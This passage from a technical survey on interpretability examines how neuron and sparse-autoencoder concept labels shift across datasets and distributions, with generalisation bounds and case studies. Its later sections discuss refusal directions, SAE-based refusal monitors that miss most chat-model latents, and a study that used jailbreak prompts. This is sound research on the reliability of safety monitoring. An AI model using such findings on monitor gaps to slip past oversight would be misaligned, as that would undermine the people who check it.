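To fix this, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose in *Navigating Neural Space* to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. In the example this gives (1, 1) in both datasets, but lowers the AUC to about 0.71. They found the same trade-off in networks where they knew the true direction because they had added the concept themselves, for instance by pasting timestamps onto photographs of skin. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction at all 13 layers they tested, while the classifier separated the pictures better. An auditor who wants to detect a concept may therefore prefer the classifier, and one who wants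 to know how the concept affects a prediction should probably use the difference. But subtracting averages only cancels variation unrelated to the concept, so if most beds in a dataset have a dog on them, the direction for "bed" will include dogs.

A direction can also have a high AUC for a concept when it represents something broader. If 2 percent of pictures contain a sofa and another 10 percent contain other furniture, a direction that responds equally to all furniture has an AUC of 0.95 for sofas. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 label-scoring methods for this kind of weakness. They randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, or randomly added enough to double them, and checked whether the score fell. Every version of AUC they tried failed one of these tests, mainly because AUC barely changes when a concept is rare. Scoring a label only on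 a neuron's top pictures also failed, because "animal" then scores as well as "pet" for a neuron that responds only to pets. Intersection over union was one of five scores that passed both tests. This supports using it to choose between labels within a dataset, but the tests did not compare datasets.

### Sampling noise

Two directions for the same concept can differ even if both come from one dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance caused by the choice of N random pictures shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and they confirm this on images, text and tables. TCAV scores often still remain unstable, because the score counts only whether S(x) is positive, and a tiny change in direction can flip the sign for pictures where S(x) is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several runs.

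Using more random pictures reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce the differences between Pascal and ADE20k or help when the concept itself has few examples. A concept in 1 percent of Pascal's images has about 60 training examples, which is few for fitting 512 weights, so some of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal could be noise. An auditor can measure the noise floor by fitting a direction to each half of the same dataset and computing the cosine between the two directions.

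### Why the labels change

A neuron's label can change because the dataset lacks the right word for what the neuron detects. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection works only as well as its dataset, since a neuron that detects an unlabelled concept will score poorly or receive some other label. Datasets can also use different names for the same concept. ADE20k has "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal has "bus" and "airplane", so a program that matches words will treat each pair of synonyms as two concepts.

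Differences in prevalence, or base rates, are easy to measure. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal's images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. The effect depends on the method:

- In the regression, the penalty tends to remove a rare concept because its weight improves the fit on only a few pictures.
- In Network Dissection, a neuron's active area is always about 0.5 percent of the total. If buses cover 1 percent of one dataset, a perfect bus detector can score at most 0.5. If they cover 0.01 percent of another, it can score at most 0.02 and fails the threshold.
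- In TCAV, a change in the concept's own base rate should matter least. If the pictures with and without the concept otherwise look the same, the ideal logistic classifier changes its constant term and keeps its direction.

Chairs, for example, appear in 16.7 percent of ADE20k's images and 13.5 percent of Pascal's, yet the cosine between the two datasets' chair directions is only 0.034. The small difference in base rates can hardly explain such a low cosine.

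Backgrounds are a more likely cause. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of composition directly, since example pictures with stripes only on the left produced a direction that represented stripes on the left. The comparison pictures matter too. For a skin-cancer classifier, directions for medical features were 50 to 65 percent accurate when the comparison pictures were random, and 60 to 75 percent accurate when doctors had marked them as lacking the feature. The two versions also measure different things, because random skin pictures may contain the feature.

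The remaining possibility is that the neurons are polysemantic, as neuron 221 in BERT may be. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both labels in at least one dataset. That check is weak, partly because 18 of the 69 have the Pascal label "bus", "airplane" or "train" and score exactly zero for it in ADE20k, which apparently uses other names. Rare objects can also miss the threshold for the reason just given, so neuron 239's score of 0.011 for "horse" in ADE20k doesn't show that it doesn't respond to horses there.

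Neuron 257's highest-scoring concept in ADE20k was "tent", at 0.042, so "autobus" scored no higher than that. Neuron 386 scored 0.067 for "autobus" in the same dataset, although it matched buses less well than neuron 257 in Pascal. Naming and rarity don't fully explain the difference. Neuron 257 probably responds to something besides buses, or only to the kind of buses in Pascal.

### Matching the training data

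Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a labelling dataset that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the classifier's final layer on each labelling dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained classifier matched 75.7 percent of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal. Part of this gap may be due to Pascal's size, since it provides only about 17 training images per scene class. For a bird classifier tested on images like its training data, the figure was 89.3 percent.

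The advice makes sense for finding out what a model has learned, because the concepts then appear at rates and against backgrounds similar to those in training. It doesn't help if two concepts always occur together in training. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red. The directions for "red" and "triangle" became almost identical. A labelling dataset with the same pattern could not show whether the network relies on colour or shape, which matters when a user gives it a red square.

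Pictures from deployment may differ from the training data in other ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a language model judged whether the labels of active SAE latents fitted each picture. The labels fitted less often on two kinds of shifted images than on familiar ones, especially in later layers. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests labels by generating pictures of the named concept. Its best method scored 84 percent on a network trained on ordinary scenes and 75 percent on one trained on aerial photographs. That drop is harder to interpret because the networks differ and the generated pictures did not closely resemble aerial photographs.

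Piratla and colleagues reduced the gap between ADE20k and Pascal from 0.41 to 0.19 by estimating the uncertainty in each concept. Their method gives almost no importance to concepts that are rare or missing. This prevents some false explanations, but a model may still depend on a concept that the labelling dataset lacks. Error bounds on a label are similarly limited if they cover only new images from the same source.

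For an audit, the labelling dataset should include a sample of deployment images, along with images that separate concepts that occur together in the training data. Annotating these images costs money, but an auditor can start without annotations by retraining the model's final layer on the labelling dataset and checking how often the retrained model's predictions match the original's on deployment images. Low agreement would be a reason to distrust the labels on deployment images, but high agreement would not prove them right, since the retrained layer uses all the network's features and the explanation uses only the concepts that someone has named.

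## What statistics can guarantee about an explanation on new data

A neuron's label can change with the labelling dataset, so an auditor would like to know how wrong a label may be on inputs outside that dataset. Statisticians have long used a classifier's error on a sample to bound its error on new data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted these bounds to neuron labels. They observed that labelling a neuron is roughly training in reverse, because the researcher fixes the network and searches for a human concept that reproduces the neuron, instead of fixing the human labels and searching for a network that reproduces them.

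### The generalisation gap

The bound uses these quantities:

- f(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, and c(x) is the probability that x shows concept c.
- C is the list of candidate concepts, and |C| is the number of them.
- D is the labelling dataset, which has n inputs.
- sim(f, c) is the similarity between neuron and concept over the whole distribution that D comes from, and ŝim(f, c; D) is the similarity measured on D.

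The chosen label ĉ is the candidate with the highest measured similarity. Some of that similarity may be luck, especially if there are many candidates. The *generalisation gap* is the largest amount by which any candidate's measured similarity exceeds its true similarity:

g = max over c in C of [ ŝim(f, c; D) − sim(f, c) ]

The main theorem limits this gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

max over c in C of | ŝim(f, c; D) − sim(f, c) | ≤ r(f, D, δ/|C|)

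Here r(f, D, δ) is the error margin for a single concept. The measured similarity differs from the true similarity by more than this margin with probability at most δ. Dividing δ by |C| widens each margin enough that the probability of any margin being exceeded is at most δ.

At worst, the measurement overrates the chosen label by r and underrates the truly best candidate c\* by r. This gives a corollary:

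sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c\*) − 2r(f, D, δ/|C|)

### An example with 1,000 concepts

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate concepts and 10,000 images and wants 95 percent confidence. Then δ is 0.05, and each concept's margin may fail with probability 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The simplest similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. Its margin is

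r = √( ln(2/0.00005) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.023

The chosen label's accuracy is therefore within about 0.046 of the best candidate's. The number of candidates matters little because it enters the bound through a logarithm. A million concepts would raise r only to 0.030.

For AUC the margin also depends on ρ, the share of images that show the concept:

r = √( ln(2/0.00005) / (2ρ(1 − ρ) × 10,000) )

If the concept appears in 0.1 percent of images, r is about 0.73. Since AUC can only lie between 0 and 1, a bound this wide guarantees nothing useful. It is this wide because only about ten of the dataset's 10,000 images contain the concept, and the other 9,990 cannot compensate for that. The actual error may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. When Yan and colleagues measured the error for last-layer neurons on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AUC had a low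 error, probably because those neurons separate their classes so clearly.

For intersection over union, the margin r has the same form as for accuracy, but n counts only images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. If the neuron is active on 5 percent of the 10,000 images and the concept is rare, n is about 500 and r is about 0.10, more than twice Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Reducing r to 0.02 would take a dataset of roughly 265,000 images. Network Dissection's much larger pixel count can't serve as n, because pixels in the same image are not independent samples.

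Accuracy has the tightest bound of these measures, but it works poorly for rare concepts. If a neuron is active on 5 percent of images, every concept found in at most 1 percent of images has an accuracy between 0.94 and 0.96. These labels differ in accuracy by at most 0.02, so a guarantee of 0.046 is too loose to distinguish them. Accuracy was not among the five scores that passed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues.

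### Bootstrap prediction sets

Yan and colleagues also ask whether a label would stay the same on a different labelling dataset. They use the *bootstrap*, a standard way to estimate sampling noise:

1. Draw K new datasets from D at random with replacement, each as large as D, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the neuron on each new dataset and count how often each concept wins.
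3. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a *prediction set* until the set accounts for a chosen number of runs, such as 95 out of 100.

They tried this on three image classifiers with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect, which finds labels using a model that matches images to text.

| Classifier | Runs won by the top concept, Network Dissection | Runs won by the top concept, CLIP-Dissect | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect |
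|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

A single Network Dissection label for a ConvNeXt neuron hides a lot of noise. Measuring that noise by resampling takes little extra computation, because the activations need computing only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30 percent to the running time.

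The paper also gives a formula for the probability that the set contains the right concept, assuming that this concept is among the candidates and that its true similarity exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. Auditors should not rely on the formula, because the theorem and its proof contain different versions. With 100 runs, a set that covers 95 of them and a 1 percent chance of error per run, the theorem's version gives a probability of 99.7 percent, while the proof's version gives almost zero.

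Both versions also treat the resamples as independent trials, although all of them come from D. Suppose one image in a thousand shows the right concept and D has 1,000 images. D then has a 37 percent chance of containing no such image, in which case the concept will not appear in any resample.

The theorem is also limited by its assumption that D is a random sample from the distribution the auditor cares about. If D is Pascal, the "true" similarity is the similarity over pictures like Pascal's. For neuron 239 in the scene classifier, resampling Pascal might return "horse" every time and resampling ADE20k "pool table" every time, so both labels would look stable. The bootstrap measures sampling noise, and it cannot detect how a label would change on kinds of data that D does not contain.

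### Adding a term for shift

A short argument extends the accuracy bound to shifted data. Let f and c each be 0 or 1, so that every input falls into one of four cells: active or inactive, with the concept present or absent. Let p(i, j) be the probability that f = i and c = j on the old data, and q(i, j) the same probability on the new data. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the four cells it equals

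TV = ½ Σ | p(i, j) − q(i, j) |

Agreement between neuron and label is one such event, so its probability can fall by at most TV. Together with the theorem, this gives

accuracy on new data ≥ measured accuracy on D − r − TV

The guarantee that the chosen label is close to the best candidate can weaken by twice as much, because the chosen label may get worse while another gets better. The margin becomes 2r + 2TV, where TV is now the largest total variation distance for any candidate.

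Yan and colleagues mention a possible chest X-ray model in which a neuron seems to represent lung opacity but actually responds to a hospital's own markings on the image. The invented figures below show what a shift could do to such a neuron. In the second column, a new hospital uses the markings differently. In the third, a prevalence shift makes opacity ten times rarer.

| | Original data | New hospital | Opacity rarer |
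|---|---|---|---|
| Active, opacity present | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Active, opacity absent | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| Inactive, opacity present | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Inactive, opacity absent | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.979 |
| TV from original data | 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Active images that show opacity | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Intersection over union | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

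At the new hospital, accuracy falls by exactly the total variation distance, so no tighter bound holds in general. The neuron is still active on 10 percent of images, and 10 percent of images still show opacity. An auditor who tracked these two rates separately would miss the change, because it affects only their joint distribution.

When opacity is rarer, accuracy rises slightly even though TV is larger, but the share of active images that show opacity falls by half. Intersection over union also falls by far more than TV in both cases. It can fall by up to TV divided by the share of inputs that are active or show the concept, using the larger of the old and new shares. For the new hospital that limit is 0.08/0.15 ≈ 0.53, and the actual fall is nearly 0.5.

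A shift in the input distribution can damage any explanation that is wrong somewhere. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, considers a region of inputs where the explanation's average error exceeds the true model's by at least d. Moving a share w of the probability into that region changes the input distribution by a total variation distance of at most w. The explanation's error then exceeds the model's by at least wd − ε, where ε is the largest difference allowed between their errors on the original data. For example, if the explanation is always wrong in the region and the model is always right, then d = 1. With ε = 0.02 and w = 0.1, the explanation's error exceeds the model's by at least 0.08 after the shift.

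This proof uses a shift chosen with knowledge of where the explanation fails, and ordinary deployment data may not concentrate in those regions. The result gives auditors a reason to search for them, but it does not show that a typical shift is as harmful.

### Comparing inputs alone

Auditors rarely have concept annotations for deployment inputs, but they can bound TV by the distance between the input distributions if the model and the meaning of the concept stay the same. The neuron's activity and the concept's presence then depend only on the input, so their joint distribution cannot change by more than the input distribution does. This bound is often too loose to be useful because the input distance is close to its maximum of 1.

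*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows how to measure the distance between old and new inputs by training a classifier to tell them apart. Suppose the classifier is right on 95 percent of the held-out inputs in each group. It then labels 95 percent of the new inputs and 5 percent of the old ones as "new". The probability of that label differs by 0.9 between the groups, so the total variation distance between their distributions is at least 0.9.

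If a label has an accuracy of 0.98 on the old data and the distance is 0.9, its guaranteed accuracy on the new data is only 0.08, even before subtracting r. Guarantees this weak would be common for text, given how easily a linear classifier separated the four corpora in the BERT experiment. The label may still work well on the new data. The classifier could be separating questions from statements, for example, and this difference matters only if it changes how the neuron's activity relates to the concept. A classifier that fails to separate the datasets doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better one might succeed.

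Ben-David and colleagues reject total variation because it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences that don't affect the error. They instead compare the datasets only on the sets of inputs where two hypotheses from a chosen class disagree. The bound then needs an extra term, the lowest combined error on both datasets of any single hypothesis in the class. If the hypotheses are candidate labels for a neuron, this term is large when no candidate fits the neuron on both datasets, which may be the case for neuron 239.

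An auditor who can annotate some deployment inputs can more simply measure accuracy on them directly. For a label fixed in advance, 1,000 random deployment inputs give a margin of error of 0.043 with 95 percent confidence, without a term for distribution shift. The total variation argument is therefore more useful for working out which changes matter than for estimating accuracy.

Activations offer another way to measure shift without annotations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, do this for SAEs and similar dictionaries. They average the matrix h hᵀ over inputs, where h is the activation vector, and call the result M. The r leading eigenvectors of M span the directions in which activations are largest, and Π is the projection onto those directions. (Here r is a number of directions, not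 an error margin.) They prove that

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/γ) ‖M_new − M_old‖

where γ is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of M_old. If γ is small, the bound is loose.

They also prove that the extra error from projecting new activations onto a misaligned set of directions grows with the square of the misalignment. An auditor can use this bound to detect when an SAE's dictionary no longer covers the activations well, but it doesn't test what the latents mean. At the new hospital in the example, a layer that responded only to markings could have the same activations as before. The auditor would then see no shift, even though the label "opacity" had become much less accurate.

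### Matching only the features in use

A bound on inputs fails because it counts every difference between two datasets. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a condition that ignores the irrelevant ones. They study classifiers whose inputs consist of N separate features. Both the true rule f and the learned hypothesis h depend on at most k of these features, which makes them *sparse*. The theorem requires about

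m ≥ constant × (d + k log N)/ε × log(1/(δε))

training examples, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules on k features are. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sparse hypothesis that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on any other distribution that matches it on the features used by f or h.

Transfer follows because whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features is the same in both datasets, so is the probability of disagreement. Everything else about the inputs may change, even enough to make the total variation distance between the two input distributions 1. For example, the only difference might be that the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog and yellow in every test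 photograph. A classifier could then separate training photographs from test photographs perfectly, but a rule that ignores that pixel would work equally well on both.

The training and test distributions must match on the features that the hypothesis uses as well as those in the true rule. Suppose the true answer is x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. The hypothesis "x₁ if x₂ is 0, otherwise the opposite of x₁" fits every training example. If x₂ is always 1 in the test data, this hypothesis is always wrong, even if the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

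The training data and new data need not match exactly. Aaronson and colleagues allow events with a probability of at least ε on the new data to have been less likely in training, by up to a fixed factor. If that factor is two, the number of examples needed roughly doubles. When no rule is perfect, they bound the error by (a + b)/s + ε, where a is the lowest achievable training error, b is the lowest sum of training and test error for any one rule, and s is 1 for an exact match and ½ for a factor of two. With a = 0.05, b = 0.12 and s = ½, the bound is 0.34 + ε, which is rather weak.

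The theorem concerns learned classifiers, but its transfer step also applies to neuron labels, with the neuron as f and the label as h. In the X-ray example, the neuron depends on markings and the label depends on opacity. The label is equally accurate at any hospital where markings and opacity occur together in the same proportions, even if the images differ greatly in other ways.

To apply the theorem, auditors must know which features the neuron uses, which is what they wanted the explanation to tell them. An auditor who believed the label would check only whether opacity was equally common at both hospitals and would miss the problem. Neurons in large networks may also depend on very many features. A more general version of the theorem replaces the k features with a few directions in the input space, but auditors would still need to know those directions.

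To illustrate the theorem, Aaronson and colleagues used census data on 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They trained logistic regressions on part of the California data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a penalty that controlled how many of 711 columns each model used. In Texas, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) peaked at 0.868 with about 102 columns and fell to 0.773 with about 702. The same models scored between 0.875 and 0.877 on held-out Californians. The models with more columns used some columns whose distributions differed more between the states.

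This fits the theorem but does not test its condition, as the paper acknowledges, because it compared each column separately and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. The number of columns was not the only cause of the fall in accuracy in Texas. Between the two weakest penalties, accuracy there fell from 0.790 to 0.773, while the number of columns rose only from 701 to 702. Larger weights probably contributed.

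### Fitting explanations to a set of shifts

Researchers can also decide in advance which data shifts an explanation should stay accurate under, and account for them when fitting it. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) does this for simple models, such as logistic regressions or sets of rules, that imitate a complex one. In its motivating example, two features are always equal in the original data. The complex model uses the second feature and the explanation uses the first, so the explanation matches every prediction. If the features become independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the explanation matches only half of the predictions.

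For an explanation E of a model B, they choose the E that minimises the error under the worst shift in a declared set S:

max over s in S of { average over x of loss( E(x + s), B(x + s) ) }

A shift s adds the same vector to every input. The set S limits both the change in each feature and the total change, so it mainly covers shifts that change a few features. In practice, they minimise a stricter quantity that lets each input have its own worst shift. If that quantity is at most ε, changing one feature by an allowed amount changes E and B by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. A small ε therefore rules out an explanation that relies on the wrong one of two correlated features, provided that S allows changes large enough to reveal the difference.

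They tested the method on records of bail decisions, school performance and diabetes diagnoses. They fitted each explanation on one state, school district or county and tested it on another. *Fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the complex model give the same answer, fell by 0 to 7 percent of its original value for the robust explanations and by 12 to 23 percent for three existing methods.

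| Explanation of the bail model | Fidelity, first state | Fidelity, second state | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3.3% |
| Robust, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 6.1% |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 13.2% |
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 19.0% |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 21.3% |

SHAP and LIME build simple models around single predictions, and Lakkaraju and colleagues combined these models into one explanation. MUSE fits rules to the whole dataset. The single robust regression had the smallest drop in fidelity (how often an explanation matches the complex model) between the two states, partly because its fidelity was never very high. In the second state, its fidelity was lower than that of SHAP or LIME. The robust rule sets did better in both states, so robustness did not require lower fidelity.

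The theory does not cover these experiments, because moving from one state's defendants to another's does not add the same vector to every record. The good results are evidence that the method can help outside the declared set of shifts, but they don't guarantee that it will. Even inside the set, the fitting procedure only approximates the worst case, by linearising the loss for regressions and by sampling shifts for rules. An auditor should ask which shifts the developer declared and measure the explanation's fidelity on deployment inputs, which requires the model's outputs but no human annotations.

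## How training data shapes the features a sparse autoencoder finds

The latents in a sparse autoencoder come from training on a body of text, so the choice of text affects which concepts get a latent at all. This differs from a neuron, which exists before anyone chooses a dataset to describe it with.

### What a latent has to be worth

An SAE turns an activation x into a list z, with one entry per latent, and then rebuilds x from that list:

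z = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column j of W_dec is the vector that latent j contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average over the training text of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most latents at zero for any one input. The columns of W_dec are usually constrained to length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. TopK SAEs, a common variant, have no such penalty and instead keep only the k largest entries of z.

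A short calculation shows why a rare concept may get no latent. Suppose the concept appears on a share p of the training tokens, where it adds a vector of length s to the activation, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, each appearance adds s² to the loss. With a latent at activation a, each appearance adds (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2. If s is larger than λ/2, the average saving per token is

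p (s − λ/2)²

With λ = 1 and s = 2, a latent for a concept lowers the loss by 2.25 each time the concept appears. If the concept appears on one token in a million, the average reduction is 0.00000225 per token. Splitting a common concept into two finer latents might lower the loss by only 0.01 per appearance, but if that concept appears on one token in a thousand, the average reduction is 0.00001 per token, over four times as much. A dictionary with a fixed number of latents therefore reaches a lower loss by splitting the common concept than by representing the rare one.

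Real concepts overlap, so other latents can usually reconstruct part of a rare concept, and training may not find the best dictionary. In a TopK SAE, a latent for a rare concept has to displace one of the k active latents instead of incurring the sparsity penalty λ. But how often the concept appears in the training text matters in both designs.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, with the same settings. One used the Pile, which the researchers treated as web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They put both kinds of text into the model's chat format, then tested each SAE on 20 random passages of each kind.

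| Training text | Test text | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Rise in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

The last column gives the effect of replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind left about a third more variance unexplained than the SAE trained on that kind, even though it used more latents.

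These averages don't show which concepts are missing, so the researchers tested one that matters for safety, refusal. They computed a *refusal direction* by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. They then ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they fired on the two groups and used regression to rebuild the direction from the top-ranked ones. It took more than 32 latents from the web SAE to rebuild the direction more accurately than a single latent from the chat SAE. The ranking was not designed to minimise the error, so a better search might need fewer web latents. But the chat SAE also had a latent closer to the refusal direction than any in the web SAE.

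The best chat latent seems to fire at the end of a harmful request. Its nearest equivalent in the web SAE fires on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occur. This fits the calculation above, since the Pile probably contains plenty of text about violence but few harmful instructions.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before its chat training. A base-model SAE trained on chat text rebuilt the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Even an SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, rebuilt the direction better than the web SAE did.

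The experiment used one very small model, one SAE design and one SAE per dataset. It compared all the chat-text SAEs with the same web SAE, so an unlucky random starting point for the web SAE would make every comparison exaggerate the effect of the text.

The direction an SAE is meant to reconstruct also depends on the data used to compute it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. An SAE that reconstructs one of these directions well may reconstruct another badly.

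### Missing latents and mislabelled ones

The refusal experiment tests whether a dictionary contains the right latent. An auditor who already has a labelled latent has to test separately whether it still fires on the same concept in new text.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines what a latent represents as the set of inputs that activate it. In an SAE with ReLU, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The set extends far beyond the training text, so a label that fits every tested input can be wrong in regions where no test inputs were available.

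In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores. Suppose k is 2, so only the two highest-scoring latents fire, and the latent for "contract law" scores 1.5. If the highest scores among the other latents are 2.0 and 0.7, it fires. If new text raises the 0.7 to 1.8, it no longer fires, although its own score is still 1.5.

An auditor can separate the two problems with labelled examples from deployment, first testing the old latent on them and then searching the whole dictionary for a better one. If only the search succeeds, the dictionary has a usable latent and the auditor was relying on the wrong one. If both fail, the dictionary probably has no single latent for the concept, though several latents together may still represent it.

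### Answerability

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied *answerability*, whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. They used Google's Gemma 2 with public SAEs of about 131,000 latents from the Gemma Scope suite. They searched for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, and then tested the best ones on four other datasets.

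| Dataset | Why a question is unanswerable | Latents chosen on SQuAD, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage lacks the answer | Best accuracy about 0.8 |
| IDK | The passage lacks the answer | A few matched a linear classifier |
| BoolQ | The passage belongs to another question | Poor |
| Equations | A variable has no value | Several did very well |
| Celebrities | The person is not famous | A few did well |

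A linear classifier trained on the full activations reached about 0.9 on SQuAD but did badly on celebrities. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the latents' transfer ranged from almost random to better than such classifiers. At layer 20, results were generally worse, and all but one of the chosen latents performed close to chance on celebrities.

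When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80 percent accuracy for each one. Luck can't explain this, because with 600 celebrity questions, the best of 131,000 latents firing at random would reach only about 59 percent. At layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those the SQuAD search had found.

Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good answerability latents exist and the standard search misses them. This conclusion is only partly convincing. A latent that activates on famous names would do well on the celebrity questions, and one that activates on undefined symbols would do well on the equations, but neither would represent answerability. A single latent that worked on all five datasets would be much better evidence.

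Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. Searching on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made transfer considerably worse, perhaps because BoolQ contains only one kind of unanswerable question. Five rewordings of the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference, so testing a latent on rephrased prompts would not have revealed the poor transfer to other datasets.

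*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested six transformations of 1,000 English prompts on 27 pretrained SAEs. The latents it selected responded more to changes in a prompt's context or wrapper than to small local edits. It selected these latents for their response to such changes, so the result doesn't show how a typical latent behaves.

### Feature drift between base and chat models

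Developers often have SAEs for a base model and want to use them on the chat model customers use. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Drift*, using six pairs of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs on each base model with 2 billion tokens of general text.

Switching the test text to conversations left about 5 percent more of the variance unexplained, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent, so the text again mattered more than the model. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little explained variance, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

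A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct activations well after fine-tuning, even when different latents are active. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both models of each pair and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17 percent of tokens. On these tokens, 10 to 50 percent of the latents active in either model were active in both. If each model had 100 active latents, they would share between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing latents fire and mostly doesn't require new ones. The overlap is probably higher on ordinary tokens, since these figures come only from tokens where the models clearly differed.

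To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents that fired most selectively on harmful instructions in the base model, then did the same for the chat model. Only 5 latents appeared on both lists. This is well above chance, because two random lists drawn from 65,536 latents would almost never share any, but a monitor built from the base model's list would still miss 59 of the chat model's 64. The prompts may explain part of the difference. The chat measurements came from the last token of the chat template and the base measurements from a line break, so the two lists come from different positions in differently formatted text.

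Even the chat model's 64 latents rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine of only 0.51, so they captured about a quarter of its squared length. This SAE was also trained on general text, and on a larger model than the one in the 2024 experiment. This finding makes it less likely that an unlucky starting point explains the 2024 result, though Galichin and colleagues did not repeat the test with an SAE trained on chat text.

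### Other languages

One experiment looked for refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B that keep their meaning in Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. It used 200 pairs of plain and jailbreak prompts, translated by a language model. Latent 14018 was positively associated with refusal in English (coefficient +0.98, p = 0.014) but negatively in Japanese (−0.79). For dozens of other latents that predicted refusal in English, the association weakened or changed sign in the other languages.

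The statistics are too weak to show that meanings changed. Testing all of the SAE's roughly 16,000 latents would produce around 230 that reach p = 0.014 by chance, even if none were related to refusal. Latents chosen for a high English score should therefore score lower in any new sample, even another English one. The Japanese reversal is harder to explain by chance alone, but it is one example picked from many. The labels are also doubtful, because a language model judged refusals from the first 30 tokens of each response, and a Japanese refusal may begin with a longer polite preamble.

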